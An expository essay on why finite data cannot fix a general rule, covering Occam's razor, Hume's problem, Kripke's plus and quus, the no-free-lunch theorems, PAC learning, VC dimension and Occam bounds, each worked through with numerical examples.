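# Simplicity Priors and Why Finite Data Cannot Fix a General Rule

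## What does it mean that finite data leave the rule open?

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 looks like repeated doubling, which gives 32 as the next term. Another rule gives the same five numbers and then 31. It counts the greatest number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points on its edge. One point gives 1 region, two give 2, three give 4, four give 8, five give 16, and six give 31.

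A *rule*, or hypothesis, is a function that gives an answer for every possible input, seen or unseen. The leap-year rule, for example, determines whether any given year is a leap year. Because examples are finite and a rule can cover infinitely many cases, several rules may fit all the examples and disagree elsewhere. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Any learner who wants to answer for unseen cases therefore has to favour some of the fitting rules for reasons that the examples do not supply. The most popular reason is simplicity, and the preference for simpler rules is often called Occam's razor. People still disagree about what simplicity is and why it should help.

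The circle rule arises naturally from counting regions. The circle starts as one region. Each line adds a region, and so does each point where two lines cross inside the circle (the count is greatest when no three lines cross at the same point). If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, then n points have C(n, 2) lines between them and C(n, 4) crossings, because every four points produce exactly one crossing. The total is therefore 1 + C(n, 2) + C(n, 4), which equals the sum of the first five entries in row n − 1 of Pascal's triangle. The whole row adds up to 2^(n−1), which is the doubling rule. Up to five points, the row has at most five entries, so the two rules agree. With six points, the row has a sixth entry, a 1, which the circle rule leaves out, so its total is one less than the doubling rule's.

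### Any finite sample fits infinitely many computable rules

A longer finite sample would still leave the rule open, and so would considering only computable rules. A *computable rule* is one that some computer program can carry out on every input. School addition is an example, since a clerk with enough time and paper can finish any sum. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) formally defines a yes-or-no rule as computable if some Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, halts on every input with the right answer. The choice of model seems to make no difference. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) reports that every effort to define a mechanical procedure precisely has arrived at the same set of functions. Some rules are not computable, such as the one that tells whether any given program will ever stop.

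The proof that fitting rules never run out takes a few lines. Suppose a program P fits the whole sample. (One always exists, as long as the sample never pairs the same input with two different answers: store the examples in a table and answer 0 to everything else.) Pick any input x outside the sample and any answer v, and write a new program Q:

- on input x, output v;
- on every other input, do whatever P does.

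Q finishes on every input because P does, and Q fits the sample because x is not in the sample. Since v could be any answer, every possible answer at x comes from some computable rule that fits. Every sample is finite and the sequence has no last term, so there are infinitely many unseen inputs. Changing P's answer at just one of them gives a different rule for each input, so infinitely many computable rules fit.

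This argument holds for a finite sample of any size. Judged by fit alone, a billion examples leave the next answer as open as five do. More data can eliminate some rules, as a sixth term of 31 eliminates doubling, but the same argument then applies to the rules that remain, so the seventh term is still open.

Q fits the data perfectly, so the reason for rejecting it must be something other than the data. One fair reason is that Q is a silly program with a patch that nobody would add, but not every rival has an obvious patch. In *Preferring Simplicity*, Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) imagine a test-taker called Lloyd who continues 1, 2, 4, 8 with 7. Lloyd's formula, −(1/3)n⁴ + (7/2)n³ − (73/6)n² + 18n − 8, has no exception clause, yet it gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 for the first four values of n and then 7.

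The "something else" is *inductive bias*, which Mitchell defined in 1980, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. In an example from Gilboa and Samuelson, two commuters check whether a bus runs in successive twelve-hour periods and see no, yes, no, yes, no, yes. Sally concludes that the bus runs in every second period. Lisa, who does not care about simplicity, reads the pattern as the binary digits of 43/128, so she expects the bus in the next period but not in the five after that. Both rules fit all the observations so far. Sally's choice might come from a taste for simple formulas or from knowing that buses tend to run by day. Gilboa and Samuelson accept either explanation, but claim that she needs some such preference from outside the evidence.

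A *prior* expresses a learner's bias as numbers, giving each rule a weight before the learner sees any data. For example, a doctor seeing a coughing patient in January gives a cold far more weight than tuberculosis before listening to the chest. Not every learner writes the weights down. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, contrast the Bayesian statistician, who fixes a prior at the start and then follows the rules of probability, with the experimenter, who supplies bias along the way by deciding which hypothesis to test next. Both need a source of bias, and the no-free-lunch theorems make this point more precise.

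*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) raises the option of reporting the range of predictions that the plausible hypotheses make, instead of picking the simplest hypothesis. The paper finds no serious foundation for picking the simplest. Reporting the range is honest and may be better for many decisions. But the computable rules that fit the data include one for every possible answer at an unseen input, so the range is informative only if scientists exclude some of these rules as implausible, and they must do so on grounds other than the data.

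### Three questions and three kinds of guarantee

People who ask whether a learner has "got it right" may want to know which rule is true, what the next answer is, or how often the chosen rule will err on new cases. A learner can easily do well on one of these questions and badly on another, and a guarantee for one often gives little assurance about another.

Knowing which rule is true means knowing the correct answer for every input. To guarantee that a rule is the true one, we must eliminate every rival, and the proof above shows that no finite sample can do this when the candidates include all computable rules. A finite sample can be enough if someone limits the candidates in advance. For example, if doubling and circle-cutting are the only two, the sixth term shows which is true. Without such a limit, the situation is usually the one Zhao describes for program testing, where wrong hypotheses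 eventually fail but nothing ever confirms the right one.

Predicting the next answer is a more modest goal than identifying the rule. Two rules that first differ at the thousandth term agree about the sixth, so a learner who needs only the sixth can ignore the difference. Guarantees about prediction give either a probability for the next answer or a limit on the number of wrong predictions over a long run. They also require a prior or a list of candidate rules, but the learner may predict well for years without ever settling on the true rule.

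Error rates are different again, because they depend on where the cases come from. *Training data* are the examples a learner learns from, and *test data* are fresh cases for checking the result. The *i.i.d. assumption* (for "independent and identically distributed") is that training and test cases come independently from the same distribution, as successive rolls of one die do. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the example of an underwater camera that photographs whatever swims past, and a learner that must pick out the seabass after seeing some hand-labelled pictures. Under the i.i.d. assumption, every rule for labelling pictures has a *true risk*, the probability that it mislabels a new one. Its error rate on the labelled pictures estimates that risk. For suitably restricted classes of rules, it is a theorem that, with high probability over the draw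 of a large enough sample, the two numbers are close for every rule in the class.

That theorem is valuable, but it doesn't establish whether the rule is true. Consider a rule that matches doubling everywhere except at the thousandth term. If an examiner picks test terms evenly at random from the first thousand, this rule errs once in a thousand tries on average. Most people would call that excellent, but the rule is still false, and anyone who needs the thousandth term gets a wrong answer every time. Sterkenburg also cautions that the word "probably" in the guarantee applies to the sampling procedure before anyone draws the sample. Concluding that this particular rule, with its low training error, probably has a low true error requires a further argument.

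Such a theorem does not apply to every problem. Gilboa and Samuelson suggest that applicants to a graduate school may resemble repeated draws from one distribution, whereas a person deciding whether to marry has a small database and no repetitions. The sequence puzzle is more like the marriage decision. Its terms come in order, and the sixth is not a random draw from the same pool as the first five, so a guarantee about error rates does not help us choose between 31 and 32.

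Confusing the questions is a real risk when judging AI systems. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested language models on addition and found that scores were near perfect for numbers of the lengths seen in training but collapsed for longer ones. The high scores were good evidence that the models could add numbers of the trained lengths, but poor evidence that they had learned the addition rule.

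### Hume's problem

The philosopher David Hume described this gap in the logic in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*. He pointed out that we can suppose the sun will not rise tomorrow without contradicting ourselves. Similarly, bread has nourished people until now, but it does not follow that the next loaf will, even if it has the same colour and texture. Program Q expresses the same idea in code, because it continues the familiar pattern in every case except one that nobody has checked.

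Hume then asked what could close the gap. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs his answer as a dilemma about the "Uniformity Principle", roughly the claim that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. A demonstrative argument, like a proof in geometry, cannot establish the principle, because nature could change course without contradiction. An argument from experience cannot establish it either, because all such arguments already suppose that "the future will be conformable to the past", as Hume put it, so this one would be circular. Gilboa and Samuelson's Lloyd raises the same objection to the claim that 16 is the right continuation because examiners like simple sequences. He asks how anyone knows this about the next examiner if only past examiners have shown it.

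Hume thought people draw these inferences out of custom or habit and could hardly do otherwise, and he did not advise anyone to stop expecting the sunrise. Henderson also notes a possible response to Hume's problem, which is to seek a demonstrative argument for the weaker conclusion that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Theorems about error rates look like arguments of this kind. They are sound mathematics, but Hume's question still applies to their premises because, as Sterkenburg observes, the i.i.d. assumption already works as a sort of uniformity-of-nature assumption.

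### Kripke's plus and quus

In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke published a puzzle, credited cautiously to Ludwig Wittgenstein, that puts a patched rule to another use. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57 and now faces 68 + 57. The answer is surely 125. A sceptic says that it should be 5, because all along this person has used "plus" to mean *quus*:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
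- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both plus and the rival rule. The sceptic agrees that 68 *plus* 57 is 125, but asks what made it the case that the person meant plus. Nelson Goodman's "grue", which covers things green before some date and blue after it, is a similar example.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke's sceptic grants perfect memory and full access to every fact about the person's mind and past behaviour, and still finds nothing that singles out plus as the rule the person meant. An explicit instruction ("count the two heaps together") doesn't help, because its words can be reinterpreted in the same way. A disposition to answer with the sum doesn't extend to numbers too large for any human to add, so the sceptic can propose a rule that differs from addition only at those numbers.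 Kripke also rejects the appeal to the simplicity of the addition hypothesis. This makes sense on the sceptic's terms, because simplicity may help to choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but it cannot supply the fact itself.

Kripke gives up the search for such a fact and appeals instead to a community of speakers, who count a person as meaning plus when that person's answers agree with theirs often enough. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, calls the issues as unresolved as when Kripke raised them, and introduces a reply by James Shaw in which regularity helps constitute meaning. On this view, the person meant addition because addition is the most uniform continuation of the good answers already given.

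Hume's problem and Kripke's are easy to confuse because both set a finite record against an unlimited rule. In Hume's, there is a fact about tomorrow's sun, and the observer will learn it by waiting. In Kripke's, waiting does not help. If the person answers 125 tomorrow, that only adds an item to the record, and the sceptic defines a new quus that departs from plus a little further on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* therefore classes the worry as metaphysical, about whether there is any fact to know. Hannah Ginsborg, in the volume edited by Verheggen, disagrees and traces the worry to a failure of knowledge, in that the person cannot tell that 125 is the right way to go on.

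If a teacher writes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 on the board, a pupil who wonders which rule the teacher has in mind faces a problem of Hume's kind, and could make some progress by asking for another term. Kripke's sceptic instead asks what makes doubling the rule the teacher has in mind, given that the teacher has also doubled only finitely many numbers.

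## Can any learner do well on every possible rule?

If a rule has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, we can count the rules that fit the data to see how far the data narrow the choice. Ebtekar and colleagues use functions whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 for an unknown function f, and has to guess f(0).

Each of the other 16 inputs could go to any of 19 outputs, so 19^16 functions fit, or about 288 quintillion. Fixing f(0) leaves 15 inputs free, so 19^15 of the fitting functions (about 15 quintillion) give f(0) = 0. The same number give f(0) = 9, f(0) = 17, or any other value. In general, with n inputs, k outputs and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) functions fit, and k^(n−m−1) of them give any particular answer at a given unseen input.

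Most people would guess f(x) = x, which predicts 0 at x = 0. Another candidate is f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) in arithmetic modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so this cubic fits too. At 0 the cubic equals −352, which is 9 more than a multiple of 19, so it predicts 9. Because 19 is prime, the product is not zero anywhere else, so the two functions disagree at all 16 unseen inputs.

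A statistician might object that the cubic comes from a large family, where a good fit is more likely to be luck. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less in this arithmetic but only 361 straight lines ax + b, and just one line fits the data. But the functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b also form a family of 361, and just one of them, the same cubic, fits the data. This second family looks like cheating because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from the cubic after seeing the data. They ask what makes it feel more tailored than the lines, other than the reader's existing preference for lines. Low degree isn't a safe general guide either, because it does badly on the function that rounds every number down to a multiple of 10, which most people would also call simple.

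A uniform prior avoids all such preferences by giving every function the same weight. After the three observations, the probability that f(0) = 0 is 19^15/19^16 = 1/19, the same as before. Under this prior, each output is like a separate roll of a 19-sided die, so seeing three of them doesn't help predict the other sixteen.

Testing guesses doesn't help predict the untested inputs. Suppose an experimenter randomly picks a function that fits the data and checks it on five new inputs. The chance that it passes is one in 19^5, or about one in 2.5 million. If the experimenter keeps trying until a function passes, they have learned five more values of f, but that function is still a random guess at the remaining eleven inputs.

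### Two theorems under one name

Computer scientists call results of this kind *no-free-lunch theorems*, because a learner that does well on some rules must do badly on others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. This is because each outcome either matches the prediction or doesn't, so for any method the eight histories correspond one to one with the eight possible patterns of right and wrong predictions.

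In 1996 David Wolpert proved a theorem of this kind for learning from labelled examples. For yes-or-no rules over a finite set of inputs, every learner has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside its training data, averaged over all possible target rules with equal weight on each. This holds for any distribution of the inputs, as long as the sample leaves some input unseen. With 19 possible outputs, the average would be 18/19. Cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method does best on held-back data, therefore has the same average error as "anti-cross-validation", which chooses whichever does worst.

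The other theorem, which does not average over targets, appears in a standard textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014). For any learner of yes-or-no rules, and any sample size up to half the number of inputs, there is a distribution of labelled inputs on which the learner has at least a 1/7 chance of an error rate of 1/8 or more, even though some rule makes no errors there. A learner that always outputs that rule would do perfectly on that distribution. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives the theorem and its proof in a form that a computer can check.

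The constants 1/8 and 1/7 come from an averaging argument. Suppose the learner gets m examples drawn uniformly at random from 2m inputs. The examples cover at most m inputs, so at least half are unseen. Averaged over all ways of labelling the 2m inputs, the learner errs half the time on the unseen ones, so its average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Some labelling must therefore give an expected error of at least 1/4. For that labelling, let p be the probability that the error rate is at least 1/8. The error rate is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in the rest, so 1/4 ≤ p + (1 − p)/8, which gives p ≥ 1/7.

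People often conflate the two theorems, but they support different conclusions. Under Wolpert's average, all learners perform equally well. The textbook theorem shows that each learner does badly on at least one distribution, so one learner could still beat another on nearly all the others. Wolpert also measures error only on unseen inputs, while the textbook theorem includes inputs the learner has memorised, which is why its proof gives 1/4 instead of 1/2. This difference rarely matters in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely, and fewer than a million examples, the two measures of expected error differ by less than about one in a million.

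### Why past success does not supply the missing assumption

Learning which bias works is itself a learning problem, and it needs a bias of its own. Gilboa and Samuelson's Lloyd made the same complaint about examiners. If straight lines have worked on a thousand earlier problems, that seems a good reason to try a line on the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues answer this by repeating the count one level up. They number the 19^19 functions in their example and define a new function F, which maps each problem's place in the sequence (first, second, third and so on) to the number of the function that turned out to be right. The learner's history is then a finite sample of F, so the same count applies to it. Among the versions of F that fit the history, exactly as many continue with the cubic as with a straight line, or with any function that has no pattern at all.

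Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether evolution is an exception, since microbes billions of years ago presumably knew very little and their descendants learn well. In an infinite population, each creature's genes make it compute some function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day there is one input x, and only the creatures that return x survive. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. If the population started with all functions in equal numbers, the survivors after day three are an even mixture of the 19^16 functions that return all three inputs unchanged. On day four, only 1/19 of them survive a new input, which is no better than chance. Natural selection in this model is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian updating from a uniform prior.

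A small bias at the start can greatly change the result. Suppose that one creature in a thousand begins by copying its input and the rest are evenly mixed. Only one in 6,859 of the rest survives the first three days, so copiers then make up about 87 per cent of the population, and about 88 per cent of that population survives day four. If that one in a thousand had computed the cubic instead, cubic creatures would make up the 87 per cent. They would all die at the next new input, and fewer than 1 per cent of the population would survive, compared with about 5 per cent by chance. Selection magnifies whatever bias is present on day one, good or bad. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that real evolution started with a useful bias, because molecules can form simple computing devices and the functions those devices compute would have been common.

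### Does the uniform average describe ignorance or a random world?

Critics of Wolpert's theorem have mostly attacked the equal weights. These amount to a very strong opinion, even though a person with no idea which rule is true might well choose them. Someone who gives equal weight to every possible sequence of 1,000 yes-or-no answers is more than 99 per cent sure, before seeing any, that between 45 and 55 per cent of the answers will be yes. After 999 yeses in a row, the same person still puts the chance of another yes at one half. Rao and colleagues, whom Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, wrote in 1995 that equal weights define "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that almost all data drawn this way are incompressible, unlike the data people want to learn from.

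Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, replies that the equal weights are a mathematical tool for comparing learners, not a claim about the world or about anybody's state of ignorance. Reading them as an assumption about knowledge is, he writes, "a category error". He also argues that it is not enough to point out that the real world is not uniform, because some non-uniform priors favour cross-validation and others favour anti-cross-validation.

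Wolpert gives an example in which cross-validation chooses between two simple methods. One gives every unseen input the label that was more common in the sample, and the other gives it the less common label. If the true rule always gives the same answer, cross-validation picks the first method and is always right, while anti-cross-validation picks the second and is always wrong. The theorem implies that under some other prior anti-cross-validation beats chance, and since the two procedures make opposite predictions, cross-validation does worse than chance under that prior. Anyone defending cross-validation therefore has to say which kind of non-uniformity the world has, and why.

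This part of the reply seems right, but Wolpert's further argument is weaker. He averages over all priors instead of all rules and finds that any two learners tie again, so that each is better under "as many priors" as the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that equal weights on priors need a defence just as much as equal weights on rules. The second average is equivalent to the first because a learner's expected error under a prior is a weighted sum of its errors on the individual rules, and an even average over all priors gives every rule the same weight.

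If a random world is possible, nobody can prove without assumptions that one learner will do better than another on unseen cases. This conclusion doesn't depend on the equal weights being correct. The textbook theorem supports it too, and uses the average only as a step in its proof. But the claim that all learners are equally good does require the equal weights to be correct, and nobody has given a good reason to think they are.

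### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask what justification a learner can still have. They distinguish methods that take only data from methods that also take a *model*, which is a set of candidate rules or a prior over them. "Choose the candidate with the fewest training errors" is a method of the second kind, because it produces no output until someone supplies the candidates. In the 19-number example, its output is 0 if the candidates are the straight lines and 9 if they are the family built around the cubic. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to the method after the candidates are supplied, when it already has a bias.

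Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the method itself can be better or worse than others. If the i.i.d. assumption holds and the set of candidates is not too large for the sample, choosing the candidate with the fewest training errors gives, on average, a true error close to that of the best candidate, while choosing the one with the most training errors gives a true error close to that of the worst. They call it an "aberration" to regard the two methods as equally justified.

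This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem, which gives both methods the same average error of 1/2. Under the uniform average, and with enough data for the guarantee to be tight, the best and worst candidates both have error rates close to 1/2. The guarantee still holds in a random world, but it is useless there because no candidate does much better than chance.

The guarantee also gives no reason to believe that the candidates include a good rule. Sterkenburg accepts that no model has an absolute justification, one that would make it work well whenever anything does. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) say that the choice of candidates depends partly on what people know about the subject, and that the analysis of this choice remains informal. In their example, a mango buyer who judges fruit by colour and softness relies on some knowledge of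 mangoes.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that defending such knowledge leads back to earlier inferences, which have their own assumptions, and eventually to Hume's problem. But they see one improvement on Hume's version. The philosopher Elliott Sober accused Hume of wrongly inferring "there is some assumption that every induction needs" from "every induction needs some assumption". The mango buyer has to assume something about mangoes, but not that nature as a whole is uniform. People can question and check a local assumption in a way they cannot check a claim about all of nature, although each check will rest on further assumptions.

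### Following whatever has worked best

In a 2019 book, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz tried to do without assumptions about the world. He proposed *meta-induction*, which means tracking how well the available prediction methods do and following the ones that have done best so far. Some strategies of this kind are mathematically guaranteed, for any sequence of events, not to fall far behind the best available method. The guarantee weakens as the number of methods grows.

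Wolpert points out that the no-free-lunch theorem still applies. The strategy, like any other, is right half the time on average over all possible sequences of yes-or-no events. This is compatible with the guarantee, which concerns the gap between the strategy and the methods it follows. If all of those methods do badly, so will the strategy. Even when two learners have equal averages, one may beat the other by a wide margin on a few rules and lose to it by a small margin on many others. Wolpert calls such differences "head-to-head" distinctions, and thinks that in conventional Bayesian decision theory they are no reason to prefer one learner. On this view, Schurz has not solved Hume's problem.

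Wolpert also accused Schurz of favouring a prior under which induction works. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, rejects this, saying that meta-induction is "not bound to any particular prior distribution". The reply is fair, since meta-induction's guarantee holds for every sequence and uses no prior. But the guarantee is only that we won't do much worse than the available alternatives. This is useful to someone choosing among weather forecasters, though it leaves open Hume's question of whether we have any reason to expect even the best forecaster to be right.

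### What changes if everything is computable

A uniform average gives almost all its weight to rules without any pattern, so it might help to consider only computable rules. Belot (2020) examines this case in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* without weighting the rules. A learner sees the digits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one at a time and predicts each before it appears. It succeeds on a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

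Every computable learner has what Belot calls an "evil twin", another computable learner that always makes the opposite prediction, and the two never succeed on the same sequence. Every computable learner also gets every digit wrong on some computable sequence, by an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. Each digit of this sequence is the opposite of what the learner predicts after seeing the earlier digits. A program can produce the sequence by running the learner and reversing its predictions, so the sequence is computable.

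If the sequences can be arbitrary, a learner fails on far more of them than it succeeds on. Each finite beginning has just one continuation that matches all the learner's later predictions, so the successes form a countable set (one that we could list in order), while there are too many failures to list. If only computable sequences are allowed, both sets are countable, and this comparison no longer shows that successes are rarer. Belot shows that they are still rare by a finer measure, which combines topology with computability.

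Despite these results, some learners are strictly better than others. Given any computable learner and the sequence that defeats it, we can build a better learner that starts by following the old one, then switches between following it and predicting that sequence each time it makes a mistake. If either strategy would eventually stop making mistakes, so will the new learner. It therefore succeeds wherever the old one did, and also on the sequence that defeated the old one. But the new learner is also computable, so reversing its predictions gives another computable sequence on which it is wrong every time.

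## What can a finite sample guarantee about prediction errors?

Putnam's argument relies on a sequence built to defeat the learner. A learner can do better if the cases come from a fixed distribution, which does not react to its predictions, and if it only has to predict about as well as the best rule in a restricted class. The standard guarantee here is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined in 1984.

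The guarantee allows for some extra error, ε, and some probability, δ, that an unlucky sample misleads us. A class of rules is PAC learnable if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size large enough that, whatever the distribution, the learner has probability at least 1 − δ of picking a rule whose true risk is within ε of the lowest in the class. We need δ because a sample of mushrooms might by bad luck contain no poisonous ones, and ε because even a fair sample will probably miss the rarest species.

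### Counting the bad rules

Suppose a mushroom guide consists of checklists over 20 yes-or-no features. A checklist can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3^20 checklists, or about 3.5 billion. Suppose also that one of them is right about every mushroom, and that the learner picks any checklist that fits all m examples. The learner might then pick a bad checklist that fits the examples by luck.

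Call a rule bad if its true risk is more than ε. A bad rule gets each example right with probability less than 1 − ε. Because the examples are independent, it gets all m right with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the *union bound*. If the class has N rules, the chance that any bad rule fits the sample is therefore less than N e^(−εm). This is no more than δ as long as

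m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the checklists, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 2,500 examples. The formula uses the logarithm of N, so squaring the number of rules, to about 12 quintillion, raises the requirement only to about 4,700. But if we allow every possible yes-or-no rule about the 20 features, N is 2^1,048,576 and the formula gives 73 million examples. That is about 69 times the number of different mushrooms the features can describe, so the learner will have seen nearly all of them before the guarantee applies.

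If no rule in the class is perfect, a similar argument limits the *generalisation gap*, the amount by which a rule's expected error on fresh data exceeds its error on the training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m) for every rule in the class. The square root makes this guarantee weaker. With 2,500 examples and the same checklists, the gap could be as large as 7 percentage points.

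### Capacity

Counting the rules in a class doesn't work when the class is infinite, such as the rules "yes if the temperature is above t" for every number t. Yet these rules are not very flexible, because none of them labels one temperature yes and a higher one no. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a measure of flexibility that also works for infinite classes. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The *capacity* of the class, or its VC dimension, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The temperature rules have capacity 1. Straight lines that divide a plane into a yes side and a no side have capacity 3, because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any four points have some labelling that no line produces.

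The central result, which Sterkenburg calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, is that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its capacity is finite. For a class of capacity d, the necessary sample size is (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε², up to constant factors.

A program can store any labels for any finite set of inputs in a table, so the class of all computable rules shatters sets of every size and has infinite capacity. No single sample size is enough for the whole class. For any proposed size, the textbook no-free-lunch theorem gives a distribution that requires more examples, even though some computable rule makes no errors on it.

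### The Occam bound

A weaker guarantee is still possible for computable rules, because we can list all programs. The union bound only requires the rules' failure probabilities to add up to at most δ, so the rules can have unequal shares of δ.

Before seeing any data, we choose a language that writes each rule as a string of bits, with no complete description forming the start of another. If we toss a fair coin to produce bits until they spell out a rule, the chance of getting a particular description of L bits is 2^(−L). Each run of tosses produces at most one description, so these chances add up to at most 1. We can therefore give each rule of L bits a share 2^(−L) of the allowed failure probability δ.

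A rule with true risk above ε fits all m examples with probability less than e^(−εm). Setting e^(−εm) equal to the rule's share, 2^(−L) δ, and solving for ε gives the *Occam bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples has a true risk of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a rule of 100 bits, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is (69.3 + 3.0) / 10,000, or about 0.7 per cent. For a rule of a million bits, it is about 6,900 per cent, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Bringing that bound down to 1 per cent would take about 69 million examples.

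The formula also shows why memorising the labels gives no useful guarantee. Storing 10,000 patternless yes-or-no labels takes at least 10,000 bits, which gives an error bound of about 69 per cent, higher than the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. For the bound to fall below 50 per cent, the rule's description must be no longer than about 7,200 bits, which is shorter than the list of labels it reproduces.

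Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth made an argument of this kind in *Occam's Razor* (1987). They showed that a learner can have a PAC guarantee even if the descriptions of its hypotheses get longer as the sample grows, as long as they grow more slowly than the sample. They concluded that Occam's razor produces hypotheses that "with high probability will be predictive of future observations". In 1990 Board and Pitt proved a converse that holds for many classes. If such a class is PAC learnable, then it has a learner that compresses the sample in this way.

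The bound limits a rule's average error on the distribution the examples came from. If a 100-bit rule correctly labels 10,000 pictures from Sterkenburg's underwater camera, it probably errs on at most 0.7 per cent of further pictures from that camera. The rule might still mislabel every picture of one rare fish, and the bound does not cover pictures from a camera in another river.

It also does not guarantee that a short rule will fit. If the 10,000 labels came from coin tosses, the chance that any rule of at most 100 bits fits them all would be at most 2^(−9,900), so a learner who finds such a rule has learned something about the data. A high bound is not evidence of a high error. The million-bit rule may be very accurate, and Sterkenburg points out that guarantees that hold for every distribution are often far too pessimistic about the real one.

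### Scarcity or simplicity?

The derivation relies on there being few short descriptions, not on the world being simple. The computer scientist Judea Pearl noticed this in 1978, in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes. After linking the simplicity of hypotheses to their credibility, Pearl added that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". Any other set with the same number of hypotheses would have given the same results.

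In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, Cosma Shalizi (2010) gives a deliberately absurd example. He lists all rules in some order and keeps only those whose position is p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of examples. The position for p = 5 has 2,185 digits, so most of these rules are enormous programs. But with 10,000 examples there are only 1,229 of them. If one fits all the data, the finite-class bound limits its error to about 0.1 per cent, which is tighter than the bound for the 100-bit rule.

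Shalizi points out that a random selection of serial numbers would work as well as the primes. This is his answer to the objection that these programs are simple because "rule number 5^(5^5)" is a short description. Most rules in a random selection have no short description in an ordinary programming language. They become easy to describe only once we have the list, because we can then name each one by its place in it, using about log₂ N bits for a list of N rules. Having few candidates and having short descriptions are therefore equivalent in this argument, provided that someone fixes the list or the language before seeing the data.

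The language must be fixed before the sample is drawn. Otherwise, anyone could look at the sample and invent a language in which their favourite fitting rule takes one bit. The formula would then give an error of about 0.04 per cent for any fitting rule, including a table of memorised labels. The proof doesn't allow this, because it assigns the shares before the draw. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David accept, in a remark that Sterkenburg quotes, that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses."

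In 2020 the philosopher Daniel Herrmann used this point to criticize Blumer and colleagues. He described an "Anti-Occam algorithm" that chooses from small sets of hypotheses with long descriptions, and derived a parallel guarantee for it. Zaman Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis replied in 2025 that such algorithms are ill-defined. Shalizi doubts that this is fair, since Anti-Occam algorithms seem well defined once we choose how to represent the hypotheses, and the original Occam algorithms depend on such a choice too. Shalizi seems right. The theorem still holds, but it can't by itself show that short rules are better bets than long ones.

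Counting parameters is no safer as a measure of simplicity. The rules "yes if sin(αx) is positive" have a single adjustable number, α, yet they can label the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in all eight possible ways. For example, α = 101π gives sin(10.1π), sin(1.01π) and sin(0.101π), which are positive, negative and positive, so the labels are yes, no, yes. The same holds for any number of inputs if we continue the series with 0.0001, 0.00001 and so on, so this one-parameter family has infinite capacity. Vapnik concluded that Occam's razor, understood as a preference for fewer parameters, is "misleading".

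Sterkenburg defends a version of the razor that applies to classes instead of single rules. A class with low capacity is simple because it can fit few patterns, and unlike description length, capacity doesn't depend on how we write the rules down. The defence is a *means-ends argument*. Anyone who wants a good guarantee must choose a class of low capacity, because the fundamental theorem shows that no other class provides one. The argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. Minimizing capacity would go too far, since a class with only one rule has capacity 0 and the best guarantee but leaves nothing to learn. How simple the class should be depends on which classes could plausibly contain a good rule.

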